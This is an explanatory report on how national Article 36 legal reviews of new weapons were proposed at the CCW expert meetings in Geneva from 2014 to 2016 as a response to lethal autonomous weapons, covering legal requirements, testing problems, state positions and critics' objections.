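# Legal reviews of new weapons as a proposed answer to lethal autonomous weapons, Geneva 2014–2016

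## What a weapons review is, and why autonomy makes it harder

A weapons review is a state's legal check on whether international law would forbid the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare, in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires this check. The treaty is part of international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. Between 2014 and 2016, the United States, the United Kingdom and others proposed building on these national reviews as a response to lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which would select and attack targets without human intervention.

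They did so under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose parties decide by consensus and use protocols to ban or restrict particular weapons. Its five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. The parties held three informal meetings of experts on LAWS in Geneva, in May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016. The meetings were for discussion, with no mandate to negotiate a treaty. UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, records that the third ran from 11 to 15 April under Ambassador Michael Biontino of Germany, who was to report in a personal capacity. The experts at the third meeting could also agree, by consensus, on recommendations to the CCW's Fifth Review Conference that December.

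The meetings never settled what LAWS are. Boulanin (2015), in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), compared the rival definitions. Some weapons already in service could count as autonomous under the American definition, but none did under the British one, which required a human level of understanding. This disagreement is a limited problem for reviewers, because they have to examine what a weapon's particular functions do, whatever the weapon is called.

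### What Article 36 requires

Some of the governments that drafted Additional Protocol I wanted a special international mechanism to judge new weapons, but the idea found little support, as Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja recount in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). The drafters settled on a single sentence that leaves the job to each state. Almost every phrase of it needs some interpretation, and the usual starting point is *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006), a manual from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL. The manual covers both the substance and the procedure of a review.

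The duty applies in the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a weapon, so it begins before the weapon is built. Lawand and colleagues take this to require several reviews. A state that makes weapons should review the concept, then the prototypes, and in any case before it signs a production contract. A state that buys them should review before purchase, and cannot simply rely on the manufacturer's assurances or another government's review. Part of the reason is financial, since procurement can take years and a ministry that consults its lawyers last may find it has paid for a weapon it cannot use.

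A weapon is "new" if it is new to the state acquiring it, even if other armies have long had it. It becomes new again when a modification changes its function.

The phrase "weapon, means or method" is broad. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, takes a weapon to be an instrument for attacks, which IHL defines as acts of violence against the adversary. A means of warfare can be equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's capacity to attack, such as a surveillance system whose data feed into targeting. A method is the general way in which forces use weapons or means, such as high-altitude bombing or sending drones in swarms. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems.

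The reviewer must decide whether the law would forbid the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances", so the answer need not be a plain yes or no. The reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use and does not have to consider every possible misuse, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon.

Finally, two competent reviews of the same weapon can produce different results because the rules that apply differ from one country to the next. The reviewer must apply the Protocol and "any other rule of international law" that binds the state. Only parties to the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, for example, have to apply that treaty. Governments also disagree about human rights law. According to Boulanin, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom see value in considering it because soldiers on peacekeeping missions sometimes do police work. Germany holds that the Protocol's new rules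 cover conventional weapons only.

As treaty law, Article 36 binds only the parties to Additional Protocol I, of which there were 174 when Boulanin wrote. The United States is not a party, but it has reviewed weapons under its own policy since 1974, three years before the Protocol existed. Writers disagree about whether the duty also binds such states as customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states generally do and accept as obligatory. Lawand and colleagues said it "arguably" does, because a state that may not use illegal weapons has to find out which weapons are illegal. Buchan is more doubtful, and the evidence favours doubt. Few parties to the Protocol are known to conduct reviews, the United States has expressly denied that Article 36 reflects custom, and Israel has praised reviews as the best instrument available without calling them a duty. Buchan does find a narrower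 obligation in the general duty of all states to respect IHL and ensure respect for it. This would require a check against IHL alone, before a weapon reaches the battlefield but not during its development.

Article 36 does not require states to disclose the findings of their reviews. The NGO Article 36, a British organisation named after the provision, observed in a briefing for the April 2016 meeting that states need not even disclose that a review is under way. Another article of the Protocol obliges parties to send one another the laws and regulations they adopt to apply it. Lawand and colleagues conclude from this that a state must share its review procedures with other parties. The duty does not extend to the conclusions of reviews. Article 36 provides for no outside oversight and sets no common method. No international body checks whether reviews take place, and each state chooses how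 to conduct them.

### The steps of a review

Under the ICRC guide, the reviewer first asks whether customary law or a treaty that binds the state already prohibits or restricts this kind of weapon. Poison, chemical and biological weapons, expanding bullets and lasers designed to blind all fail at this step, and the review can end there.

If no specific rule applies, the reviewer turns to the general ones. IHL forbids weapons of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, a rule that protects combatants. To apply it, the reviewer needs medical evidence on the size of the wounds, the proportion of victims likely to die, and whether a reasonably equipped hospital could treat the survivors, and weighs this evidence against the weapon's military purpose. IHL also forbids indiscriminate weapons, meaning those that users cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose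 effects they cannot limit as the law requires. Applying this rule takes technical evidence on the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, the area the weapon covers, and the danger it leaves for civilians once it has served its purpose. The Protocol adds a rule against widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment.

The Martens clause, which dates from 1899, still applies when no treaty or customary rule does. It refers to "the principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". Lawyers disagree about whether it can make a weapon unlawful by itself or only guides the development of other rules.

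Reviewers approve many weapons with conditions. Lawand and colleagues give the example of a weapon whose destructive radius is so wide that a commander would struggle to use it lawfully against a target surrounded by civilians. The reviewer can approve such a weapon and have limits written into the rules of engagement, or ask for changes to the design. If the law forbids the weapon outright, development or purchase should stop, according to the guide, although in some countries the reviewer's finding is formally only advice. An approved weapon needs a fresh review if it is modified or if new evidence emerges about its performance or effects. A state that joins a new treaty may also have to re-examine weapons it already owns.

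The ICRC last revised the guide, which is the standard manual, in November 2006, about eight years before the first CCW meeting on LAWS. ICRC's *Legal review of new weapons*, an account of a round table held in September 2016, reported that an update was in progress. The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019) said the new version was still on its way, and Buchan was citing the 2006 text in 2026.

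### Unlawful by nature, or unlawful in use

A weapons review depends on the difference between a weapon that is unlawful by nature, such as poison, and a lawful weapon used unlawfully. A rifle is accurate and permitted, but a soldier who aims it at a civilian breaks the law. The reviewer can approve the rifle without knowing where anyone will point it, because the person who fires it has to apply the law to each attack.

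Three rules govern that decision. The rule of distinction allows soldiers to attack only combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, and to cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that it would break either of the other two rules.

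An autonomous weapon separates the user from the moment when these judgments have to be made. Once the user activates it, its sensors compare the surroundings with a stored target profile, and a match triggers a strike. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) concludes that users must assess in advance the lawfulness of every strike the weapon could make, over the whole area and the whole time it is active. Not everyone agrees on where an "attack" begins and ends when one activation can produce several strikes. The ICRC counts each engagement of a specific person or object as an attack that starts at activation, because no human decides anything afterwards.

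Some of this assessment moves even further back, to the reviewer. The software's ability to tell a tank from a bus depends on its design, and the officer who switches the weapon on can do little about it. Boulanin explicitly contrasts automated weapons with rifles, arguing that the lawful use of an automated weapon depends primarily on how the system itself functions. Reviews have traditionally centred on the rules about weapons, but *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2021) argues that reviews of artificial intelligence (AI) used in targeting must also cover the rules about attacks.

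A reviewer can test beforehand whether a weapon recognises a simple object, but can hardly test whether its attacks would be proportionate, because the military advantage of destroying a bridge, for example, depends on what the commander is trying to achieve that day. Boulanin wrote in 2015 that no existing weapon could weigh military advantage against civilian harm, and that it was debatable whether any ever would. A target's status can also change between activation and strike. A warship stays a military objective, but a house is one only while an army uses it for military purposes, and a soldier who surrenders may no longer be attacked. The practical remedy is for the reviewer to limit the weapon's use to certain kinds of target, areas, durations and surroundings, so that it meets fewer situations nobody has assessed.

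In the ICRC's reading of the law, a weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its user cannot understand, predict or explain its output, because using it amounts to firing blind. On that view, unpredictability is itself a ground for prohibition, and attaching conditions to the weapon's approval would not make it lawful. The ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about what limits the existing rules place on autonomy.

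### The problem of testing

A weapons review depends heavily on how the weapon behaves, so the reviewer needs evidence of its behaviour. SIPRI held a seminar on this practical side of reviews in Stockholm on 29 and 30 September 2015, with participants from France, Germany, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Boulanin's paper presents the author's own conclusions from the seminar.

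Engineers have to test an autonomous weapon's sensors, then its software, then the whole system, and perhaps also how it performs when a satellite or radar it relies on fails. The software may run to millions of lines. It also uses a model of the world, and an event missing from that model can cause a reaction nobody anticipated. Boulanin found that engineers still lacked a reliable method for testing advanced autonomous functions. There was also no agreed standard for how often a weapon should recognise a lawful target, whether 80% of the time or every time. Boulanin thought reviewers could decide this only case by case, according to the target, the weapon's effect and the place of use.

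Cost may be the most basic obstacle, since only a few states could afford such tests. States could leave some testing to the manufacturer on agreed terms, use computer simulations, or share the work with allies. But they may not want to pass on results if doing so would reveal technical secrets or expose them to liability. Boulanin also recommended technical training for the lawyers and legal training for the engineers.

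Suppose a munition circles over an area, searches for armoured vehicles by their heat and radar signature, and dives on whatever matches. To show with 95% confidence that it picks the wrong object less than once in 1,000 uses, a reviewer would need roughly 3,000 independent trials without an error. This is because, if the true error rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of *n* trials without an error would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 trials. If one error occurred, the reviewer would need about 4,700 trials in total. A standard of one error in 10,000 would take some 30,000 trials without an error.

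The result holds only for conditions like those of the trials. Testers who worked in dry, open country have learnt little about how the same munition would perform in sleet beside a motorway, among lorries and farm machinery. Four kinds of terrain and three kinds of weather make twelve combinations, and testing each to the same standard would take 36,000 trials. Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies* (2018) reports that Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency made a similar point at a SIPRI event. He said that a system taken outside its "design space", the context for which its makers intended it, soon becomes unpredictable. Simulation is cheaper than live trials, but the reviewer has to trust the simulator. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* warns that relying on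 simulation alone could lead to catastrophic oversights, because real-world testing reveals hidden faults.

Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from data, has made all this harder. Developers cannot always explain why a neural network responds as it does, so a good test record may be, in Buchan's words, "more luck than judgement". The imaginary munition might have learnt to recognise the sand around the tanks in its training images instead of the tanks. An enemy may also try to deceive it, for example by altering a school bus until the system takes it for a military transport. Three thousand ordinary trials provide no evidence of how the munition would handle such deception, because the arithmetic holds only if nobody is choosing the conditions to cause a failure.

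The weapon may also change after its review. In their Lieber Institute article, Goussac and Liivoja compare acquiring some military AI to buying a service, because the developer keeps changing the software to maintain its safety and performance. The company may hold much of the test data behind contractual and proprietary barriers. The ICRC holds that a state must repeat the review whenever learning alters how a weapon selects or engages targets. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service. Buchan thinks this goes further than Article 36 requires. On Buchan's reading, a state must conduct a new review only after a material change. Making a drone lighter and more fuel-efficient would not require one, but altering defensive software to strike back at an enemy's networks would. This test is harder to apply to a retrained neural network, because the reviewer may not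 know whether the change was material until somebody reruns the trials.

When the experts cannot show that a system is predictable, Buchan would have the reviewer impose strict conditions, such as purely defensive use, a stable environment or direct human control throughout, and refuse approval if these are not enough. *Iterative Assessment*, a research paper from the Asser Institute in The Hague, is more permissive about uncertainty. It proposes repeated reviews and continued assessment after deployment, and accepts that some initial accidents may be unavoidable, provided that armed forces report and analyse them so that they seldom recur. The ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict.

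## The proposals to share how reviews are done

States that face these testing problems can learn from one another, and from 2014 the United States wanted the CCW to help them do so. It proposed a non-binding document on best practices for reviewing weapons. Other governments described their own procedures or suggested guides and peer review. Nearly all of this concerned who reviews weapons, how, and at what stage. The NGO Article 36 noted in April 2016 that calls to share information tended to leave out what a review of a particular weapon concluded and why.

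### The American proposal

Weapons reviews were already a topic at the first informal meeting, in May 2014. *The International Discussion Continues* (2016), a Just Security post by two people who attended the 2016 meeting, says that Sarah Knuckey's account of the 2014 meeting identified four issues for the future: definitions, human control, accountability and weapons review. According to Mary Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2014), delegates accepted that existing law applies to all new weapons but disagreed about whether LAWS would break it. Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of NGOs that wants a ban, and wrote detailed records of all three meetings. The American delegation still spoke in general terms that year, arguing that a robust policy process could reduce the risks of developing new weapons.

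The United States made the proposal on 13 November 2014, when the CCW's parties met to plan the next year's work. In *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, Meier (2014) asked them to give more attention to how states evaluate new weapons. Meier suggested that the talks could produce a set of best practices for the development of LAWS, which the parties might adopt by consensus in time for the 2016 Review Conference. With that prospect, the United States could support extra meeting time on the subject in 2015. Meier called this a "positive first step" and thought it premature to decide where the wider discussions should lead.

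At the second informal meeting, in April 2015, the American delegation to the CCW explained its practice, which combines a legal review with a separate policy on autonomy. The *U.S. Delegation Statement on Overarching Issues* (2015) sets out the legal part. The review rules out a weapon on much the same grounds as the ICRC guide: a specific prohibition, superfluous injury or an inherently indiscriminate nature. Reviewers also ask whether the weapon needs legal limits on its use, special training or its own rules of engagement. The delegation said that this approach "applies equally to LAWS".

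The policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 from 2012, requires senior officials to approve proposals for autonomous weapons, sets technical criteria for them, and assigns responsibility for overseeing their development. Meier (2015) explained in *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts* that it is meant to make failures that could lead to unintended engagements less likely and less serious, and to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive neither encourages nor prohibits LAWS. At the time, it allowed lethal autonomous weapons without higher approval only if they operated under human supervision, defended crewed bases and vehicles against very fast or massed attacks, and did not select people as targets.

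Because of this practice, the Americans wanted the shared document to cover more than Article 36 does. A legal review can establish that no rule forbids a weapon, but it does not have to settle who should approve the weapon or how its operators should train. The delegation therefore urged states to carry out operational, safety and policy reviews as well.

At the end of the April 2015 meeting, the United States asked the parties to agree in November on an outcome document, such as a list of best practices or a political declaration. According to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2015), the document would lay out a review process for all weapons, which a state would need to follow only if it was considering acquiring one. It would be an "interim step" that did not endorse LAWS, and discussion of the other questions would continue.

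In November 2015 the parties instead agreed to hold a third informal meeting, and the Americans returned to the subject there on 11 April 2016. In their opening statement, *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, Meier (2016) asked the Fifth Review Conference to begin work on a non-binding document describing "a comprehensive weapons review process". The document would contain policy, technical, legal and operational best practices that states could use for LAWS or any other weapon with advanced technology. Meier argued that it would make reviews better and more consistent, and give the CCW something concrete to do in the near term while states worked out what LAWS were.

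By 2016 the Americans were asking for more than they had in 2014, but on a later timetable. They had first hoped for a finished text by the Review Conference, and now they were asking the conference to start work on one.

On 13 April 2016 the US delegation described what a comprehensive review of weapons with autonomous functions should involve. *Report on Activities* (Wareham 2016) records that the delegation particularly stressed ensuring that such a weapon is "sufficiently predictable and reliable", and that it repeated the call for best practices. Two days earlier Meier had said that reviews should also cover the relationship between the operator and the machine. The Americans wanted reviewers to examine this relationship from the start of development, because people exercise judgment when they design and deploy a weapon as well as when they attack with it. For the same reason, they preferred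 the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" to "meaningful human control".

The word "sufficiently" does not specify how predictable or reliable a weapon must be, which is the hardest question. A best-practices document could easily have recommended that every state test for both, but setting a minimum for either would have required a standard that engineers and lawyers did not have.

### The British position

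The United Kingdom valued reviews as highly as the United States did but wanted the CCW to do less. In April 2015 its delegation said there was no reason to think IHL could not deal with an evolution in automation. It welcomed discussion of how states review weapons but, as Wareham records, was "not convinced" of the value of additional guidelines or legislation. As worded, that reservation covered even the kind of non-binding guide the Americans had in mind.

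A year later the British delegation opposed a pre-emptive ban. It argued that a ban was unnecessary as long as states made sure, before approving weapons, that they could be used lawfully. It also said it was "too soon to ban something we cannot define"; reviews do not depend on such a definition.

According to *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems*, an April 2016 paper by the NGO Article 36, the United Kingdom appears to be the only state to have explicitly ruled out new international law. Other governments called a ban premature, which left them free to change their minds. Article 36 also points out that the United Kingdom had taken similar positions early in the talks on incendiary weapons, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions.

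The British were unusually open about their procedure. Before the 2016 meeting, the UK Ministry of Defence published *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016), which explains who reviews weapons and when. The reviewers are serving military lawyers from the navy, army and air force at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, a ministry think tank outside the three services' chains of command. They review equipment when the ministry commits money to developing a capability, when it commits fully to buying a particular item, and when the finished item enters service. If troops need something urgently, the lawyers may give advice orally and write it up later.

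One lawyer follows each new technology through its development and asks for all the relevant documents, including the results of trials and computer modelling. The procurement team checks that the lawyer has understood the system correctly. A second lawyer then reviews the draft, and both sign it. Software that processes target data also needs a review. When the lawyers decide that something needs no review, they record that decision.

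The ministry describes the result as legal advice, which may record limits on a weapon's use, but does not mention any power to veto a purchase. The lawyers' influence seems to depend on timing, because an early warning can save the ministry from spending heavily on something it cannot lawfully use. The Americans describe a stricter system of their own, in which the legal review itself can prohibit a weapon and senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons.

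At the session on 13 April 2016, the British delegation outlined five main areas that its reviews cover. It placed responsibility for the use of a weapon on the human operator and the chain of command above them. It also described an "intelligent partnership", in which people remain central and autonomous systems assist them.

The main British contribution to sharing took place outside the CCW. In autumn 2015 the lawyers' centre held what the ministry calls the first international Weapons Review Forum, to share good practice. Fourteen states discussed their procedures among themselves and, in other sessions, met academics, procurement teams and representatives of the defence industry. The ministry planned a second forum for 2016. It acknowledged that national security will always restrict what a state can publish, because reviews deal with classified information about how weapons perform.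 Officials can be more open in a closed forum than in a public document, but states and campaigners who do not attend learn little from it.

### What other states offered

The fullest exchange at the CCW came on 13 April 2016. The UNODA (2016) programme set aside time for states to present their Article 36 procedures, "with an emphasis on possible best practices and/or benchmarks". It also listed best practices for testing, including tests of civilian autonomous systems.

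Four invited experts opened the morning. Gilles Giacca of the ICRC explained the legal review of new weapons. Lieutenant Colonel Christopher Ford of the US Naval War College recommended best practices, including questions reviewers should ask about autonomy and testing. Kimberley Trapp of University College London argued that battlefields are complex enough to require human control over weapons. Neha Jain of the University of Minnesota discussed how criminal law deals with command responsibility, recklessness and negligence. Representatives of 22 states then spoke.

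Several of them described how their governments review weapons:

- Germany has a permanent steering group for legal reviews in its defence ministry, and its delegation circulated a paper with further details and examples.
- Belgium shared a presentation that its Legal Review Commission had prepared.
- Japan's legal team shares a review internally at each phase of an acquisition.
- Sweden gave a short account of its experience.
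- Israel said that the end goal of a review should be to ensure that the weapon is "reliable and predictable", much the same test as the American one.

These descriptions are useful to a government that wants to set up its first review procedure. It could see, for instance, that Germany assigns reviews to a standing group inside the ministry and that Japan repeats them as a purchase advances. The descriptions are less useful for judging how strict the reviews are, because a sound procedure can still apply a lenient standard.

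Germany had gone further in 2015, when it suggested that the CCW could provide a framework for publishing national procedures and offered to help build consensus on a "transparency instrument". It also paid for that year's SIPRI seminar and the research around it, as SIPRI acknowledged. Germany supported reviews even though it did not expect LAWS to pass one, since it thought they would never have the technical capability to comply with IHL. It also ruled out acquiring weapons that could take life-and-death decisions without any possibility of human intervention.

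Sweden also favoured sharing information. It supported the idea of a national focal point, an office in each country that would collect information on autonomous weapons. Swedish delegates called reviews "crucial" but thought it might be too early to judge in general whether LAWS were lawful.

The Netherlands wanted states to examine one another's work. In 2015 it listed a peer-review process for Article 36 among the topics for future meetings, and in 2016 it proposed a guide to best practices, including meaningful human control over the deployment of autonomous weapons. Unlike the American plan, the Dutch guide would have included a standard for the use of force, and the United States disliked the wording of that standard. The two governments could have agreed to write a guide and then disagreed over its central passage.

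Switzerland called for best practices in 2015 and said that states should provide enough technical resources to test whether an autonomous weapon behaves predictably and lawfully, and should not field one that does not. In 2016 the Swiss delegation made this part of a broader "compliance-based approach". It defined LAWS by function, as weapons that can wholly or partly take over tasks that IHL regulates when people use force, such as deciding whether a target is lawful. The question is then whether the weapon and its users can still carry out those tasks as the law requires.

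This definition was deliberately broad. It covered partial as well as full replacement of a human, and the Swiss thought it premature to draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable systems. Canada supported the approach, saying that the importance of reviews underscored the approach's "value and utility". New Zealand also endorsed it, but asked whether states had the technical knowledge to analyse whether a breach of IHL had occurred.

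The Just Security post lists 14 states that endorsed reviews as critical to the lawful use of autonomous weapons: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland, Russia, Sierra Leone, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. It names China and India as the only exceptions among the states that addressed the subject. Ford, who had presented best practices at the meeting, co-wrote the post in a personal capacity.

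The figure is a fair guide to how many governments spoke well of reviews, but it does not measure support for the American document. Russia, for example, said in that session that it strictly complied with its duty to review new weapons, which is not the same as asking for a common text. The list also omits Switzerland, despite the Swiss proposals. The two exceptions look too few, because Wareham records that Brazil agreed with China's comments and that Zambia called reviews insufficient. By coincidence, Wareham also counted 14 states in favour of a pre-emptive ban by the end of the week, none of which is on this list.

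### The argument for starting with reviews

No delegation set out the whole case in one place, but together the supporters' statements make this argument:

1. Existing law already applies to LAWS.
2. A weapons review applies that law before anyone uses the weapon.
3. If more states reviewed weapons, and did it better, fewer unlawful systems would enter service.
4. States can agree on how to review weapons now, but cannot yet agree on a definition of LAWS or on a ban.

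It follows that the CCW should begin with reviews.

Almost nobody disputed that IHL applies. Even Russia, which saw little else in common among the delegations in 2015, said there was agreement that everyone must abide by it. But IHL can apply in full and still permit a great deal. In its 2015 statement, the U.S. Delegation to the CCW argued that a weapon's lawfulness depends on whether a rule prohibits it, not on whether a rule authorises it, and that no specific provision of IHL prohibits or restricts autonomy. On that reading, a reviewer who finds no prohibition should approve the weapon.

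The second premise is about timing. Reviews have an advantage over war crimes trials because trials come after the harm. The NGO Article 36 quotes one state, unnamed in its main text, that described reviews as a process "developed exactly for situations like the one we are now facing".

Reviews clearly had room for the improvement described in the third premise. Kathleen Lawand, who headed the ICRC's arms unit and helped write its guide, said in a speech in April 2016 that states had "under-implemented" Article 36. According to *Autonomous weapons systems*, the ICRC's report of the speech, she described the unprecedented attention to reviews as a "very positive spin-off" of the CCW talks and called the British government a key voice in promoting reviews. It is harder to establish whether better reviews would keep out unlawful weapons. Reviewers would need the evidence to recognise such a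 weapon and enough authority to stop it, and the states that described their procedures in Geneva differed on both.

The fourth premise is a political judgment. A ban was plausibly out of reach, because the CCW decides by consensus and several governments with advanced armed forces opposed one. A text on reviews would be easier to agree on, since it would bind nobody and states could write it without first defining LAWS. Even so, agreement was not easy. China, India, Russia and Belarus had called transparency premature in 2015, partly because nobody had defined its subject, and the Americans had already had to lower their ambitions for the document.

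Supporters also differed over what would come next. The British considered existing law and proper reviews enough. William Boothby and Eric Talbot Jensen, two of the legal experts invited to the 2015 meeting, held a similar view. They rejected a ban and a moratorium and suggested concentrating on Article 36 instead. Australia, the Netherlands and Turkey said in 2016 that existing IHL was sufficient, but a government can consider the rules sufficient and still want more work on how to apply them, as the Dutch did.

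Other states saw reviews as a beginning. Germany described a CCW framework for transparency as a "first step" and wanted a formal group of experts to take the work further. Ghana, which supported a ban, said in 2015 that work on reviews must be part of a drive towards a convention prohibiting weapons that do not comply with IHL and human rights law. The Americans set no such goal for their "interim step". In 2014, 2015 and 2016, Meier told the other delegations that it was too soon to decide where the talks should lead.

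## The objections: secret, uneven and too narrow

Few critics of the American proposal objected to weapons reviews themselves. Elizabeth Minor, who wrote the NGO Article 36's briefing paper for the April 2016 meeting, called efforts to improve and spread them "welcome and necessary". Minor objected to relying on reviews as the answer to LAWS, because each government that wanted the weapons would then decide for itself whether they were acceptable. Minor's case rests on six weaknesses of reviews, most of which other critics in Geneva also pointed out.

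### Secrecy

A state may keep even the existence of a review secret, and the supporters' offers to share procedures would not have changed that. At a side event during the 2016 meeting, Miriam Struyk of PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, said that checks on cars, medicines and food sometimes seem stricter and more open than checks on weapons (Struyk, 2016, *Transparency is not enough*).

Governments reply that the files contain military secrets and manufacturers' data. This is a good reason to withhold test results but a weaker one to withhold the review's conclusion. Governments also differ in how much they withhold. The *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) collects nine governments' answers to a questionnaire. The United States classifies all its review records but can share some of the information with a foreign buyer. Belgium does not classify its records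 but shows them only to people who need them for their work. In Sweden, anyone can ask for the record of decisions and for unclassified documents. New Zealand's law on official information may also give the public access.

The ICRC suggested that states could explain how they had satisfied themselves that weapons already in service with some autonomous functions complied with IHL, a more useful exchange than one about procedure. This would disclose their conclusions, but only about weapons already publicly known. The ICRC's guide also asks states to consider telling others when a weapon fails a review, but Minor found no evidence that any state had done so. Boulanin (2016) reports in *Mapping the Debate on LAWS at the CCW* that Russia doubted in 2015 that states would agree to share any information about their weapons programmes.

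### Coverage

In April 2016 Minor put the number of states known to have a review procedure at fewer than thirty. The same week, Struyk cited a SIPRI estimate of 15 to 20. These counts include only procedures that researchers have heard of, so they miss any state that reviews its weapons in secret. The latest figure, given by Buchan in 2026, is that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews, but it comes from a 2019 article in The Strategist. Even by Minor's higher figure, at most about one in six parties to Additional Protocol I is known to have a procedure.

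The best reply is that most of the states not known to review new weapons were not about to build autonomous ones. The ten states that Boulanin named in March 2016 as having review procedures include the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Russia, but not China or India. Minor also pointed out that nobody knew whether every state that might develop or buy LAWS conducted reviews. Buyers matter because a weapon that only a few countries can design may later be on sale to many.

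Supporters could also say that low coverage is the problem they wanted to fix. Minor answered that raising coverage would be a slow and indirect way to deal with LAWS, and that outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had worked. The history of reviews suggests it would be slow. Switzerland, one of the keenest supporters of reviews in Geneva, did not conduct them systematically until 2007, thirty years after states adopted the Protocol.

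### Inconsistency

Two careful reviews of the same weapon can reach opposite results. New Zealand has joined the treaty that bans cluster munitions, so its reviewer has to reject them. The United States has not joined, and its defence department regarded them as legitimate weapons with distinct military advantages, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen.

No treaty on LAWS divides states in this way, but they still review weapons differently. Belgium's commission considers human rights law, especially the right to life, while American reviewers usually do not. Norway takes account of rules that it expects to bind it soon, while Belgium considers only current law. In New Zealand, a weapon that fails the review cannot enter service. In Norway, the minister or the chief of defence can set the reviewers' advice aside, although in practice it carries great weight.

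The most important difference for autonomous weapons may be over reliability. The United States and Israel wanted reviewers to check it. The Dutch usually leave it out of the legal review because procurement officials already check it, though reviewers can consider it if they have the data. But procurement officials may well ask whether a weapon is safe for Dutch soldiers and worth the money without asking whether its errors would make it unlawful.

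A best-practices document could have helped here, for example by advising every state to consider reliability in its legal review, but it would have done less to make the results consistent. Minor expected states with different legal cultures to keep interpreting the same general rules differently, some of them permissively. Minor argued that an international agreement on LAWS would help reviewers, because those who interpret their task most narrowly look mainly for explicit prohibitions. But an agreement binds only the states that join it, and states still disagree over cluster munitions despite a treaty.

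### Track record

On 13 April 2016 India asked the states that conduct reviews how many times they had rejected a weapon during study, at deployment or afterwards. Wareham's account of the session records no answer. The NGO Article 36 had reported a lack of evidence that reviews had kept problematic weapons out of service. Its source was a 2012 article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, co-written by Richard Moyes of the same NGO.

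There is better evidence that reviews change how armed forces use weapons. The Netherlands told Boulanin and Verbruggen that it had approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions. These conditions bind the entire armed forces. In 2015 the Dutch commission extensively rewrote one of its earlier opinions. Belgium's commission recommended guidelines on safe distances for non-lethal projectiles, based on tests that included firing them at stand-ins for the human body.

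Refusals are harder to find, partly because of how the system works. When a Dutch review is heading for a negative result, officials tell the requesting service early on, so that it can withdraw the request or propose another weapon. If it does, the review has stopped a weapon without a formal rejection. Designers may also avoid ideas that they expect the lawyers to refuse. A short list of rejections could therefore mean that reviews work well or that they hardly work at all. The Dutch account gives no figure for how often services withdraw requests. The Swedish account gives the number of cases its reviewers handle, two or three a year, but not the number they turn down. Either government could presumably publish the missing figure without revealing anything about any particular weapon.

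Struyk pointed out that states had needed treaties to deal with blinding lasers and cluster munitions, which suggested that national reviews had not been enough to prevent unacceptable harm. This is a fair point about reviews as a safeguard, but it does not show that the reviewers did their job badly, because they had little ground for refusing a weapon that no existing rule clearly prohibited.

### Scope

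Reviewers examine a particular weapon, but the argument in Geneva was about how far people may let machines decide to use force. Minor described LAWS as a shift in human control that a set of developing technologies would make possible. A state might approve a missile that chooses among warships in a small area for ten minutes, then one that searches for an hour, and later a drone that hunts vehicles on land for a day. Each weapon would differ only a little from the last, and each approval would make the next easier, but no reviewer would have to consider whether the state should have gone so far.

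A review may also come too late to question whether a state should have autonomous weapons at all. If the ministry has already decided to acquire them, its lawyers may only check whether a particular weapon breaks a specific rule. Struyk added that IHL reviews do not appear to consider whether LAWS would make governments more willing to use force, or would spread to armed groups and autocratic regimes. Outsiders also did not know whether reviewers took the Martens clause and wider ethical concerns seriously. The next year, Boulanin and Verbruggen reported that Belgium keeps the clause in mind, New Zealand does not specifically consider it, and the Dutch include some ethical considerations without necessarily calling them that.

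Brazil said that Additional Protocol I seemed to be about the actions of human beings and questioned its relevance to machines. Norway similarly observed that many core rules of IHL presume human judgment.

The Americans had a partial answer to the objection that legal reviews were too narrow, because their comprehensive review would have covered policy and operations as well as law. Any government can tell its officials to consider ethics, escalation or human control, but it would still be setting its own standard.

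### Authority

China said that it saw value in reviews but called them "unilateral self-discipline mechanisms" and pointed to their failures. Wareham records that China also asked whether biological and cyber weapons had been reviewed before they were used. The NGO Article 36 objected that LAWS would affect people far beyond the states that owned them, while other governments would have no formal way to comment on or object to a review. Within the acquiring state, a small team made up largely of lawyers might make the decision. Minor thought that governments should make decisions about the future of warfare together, for reasons of both democratic accountability and competence.

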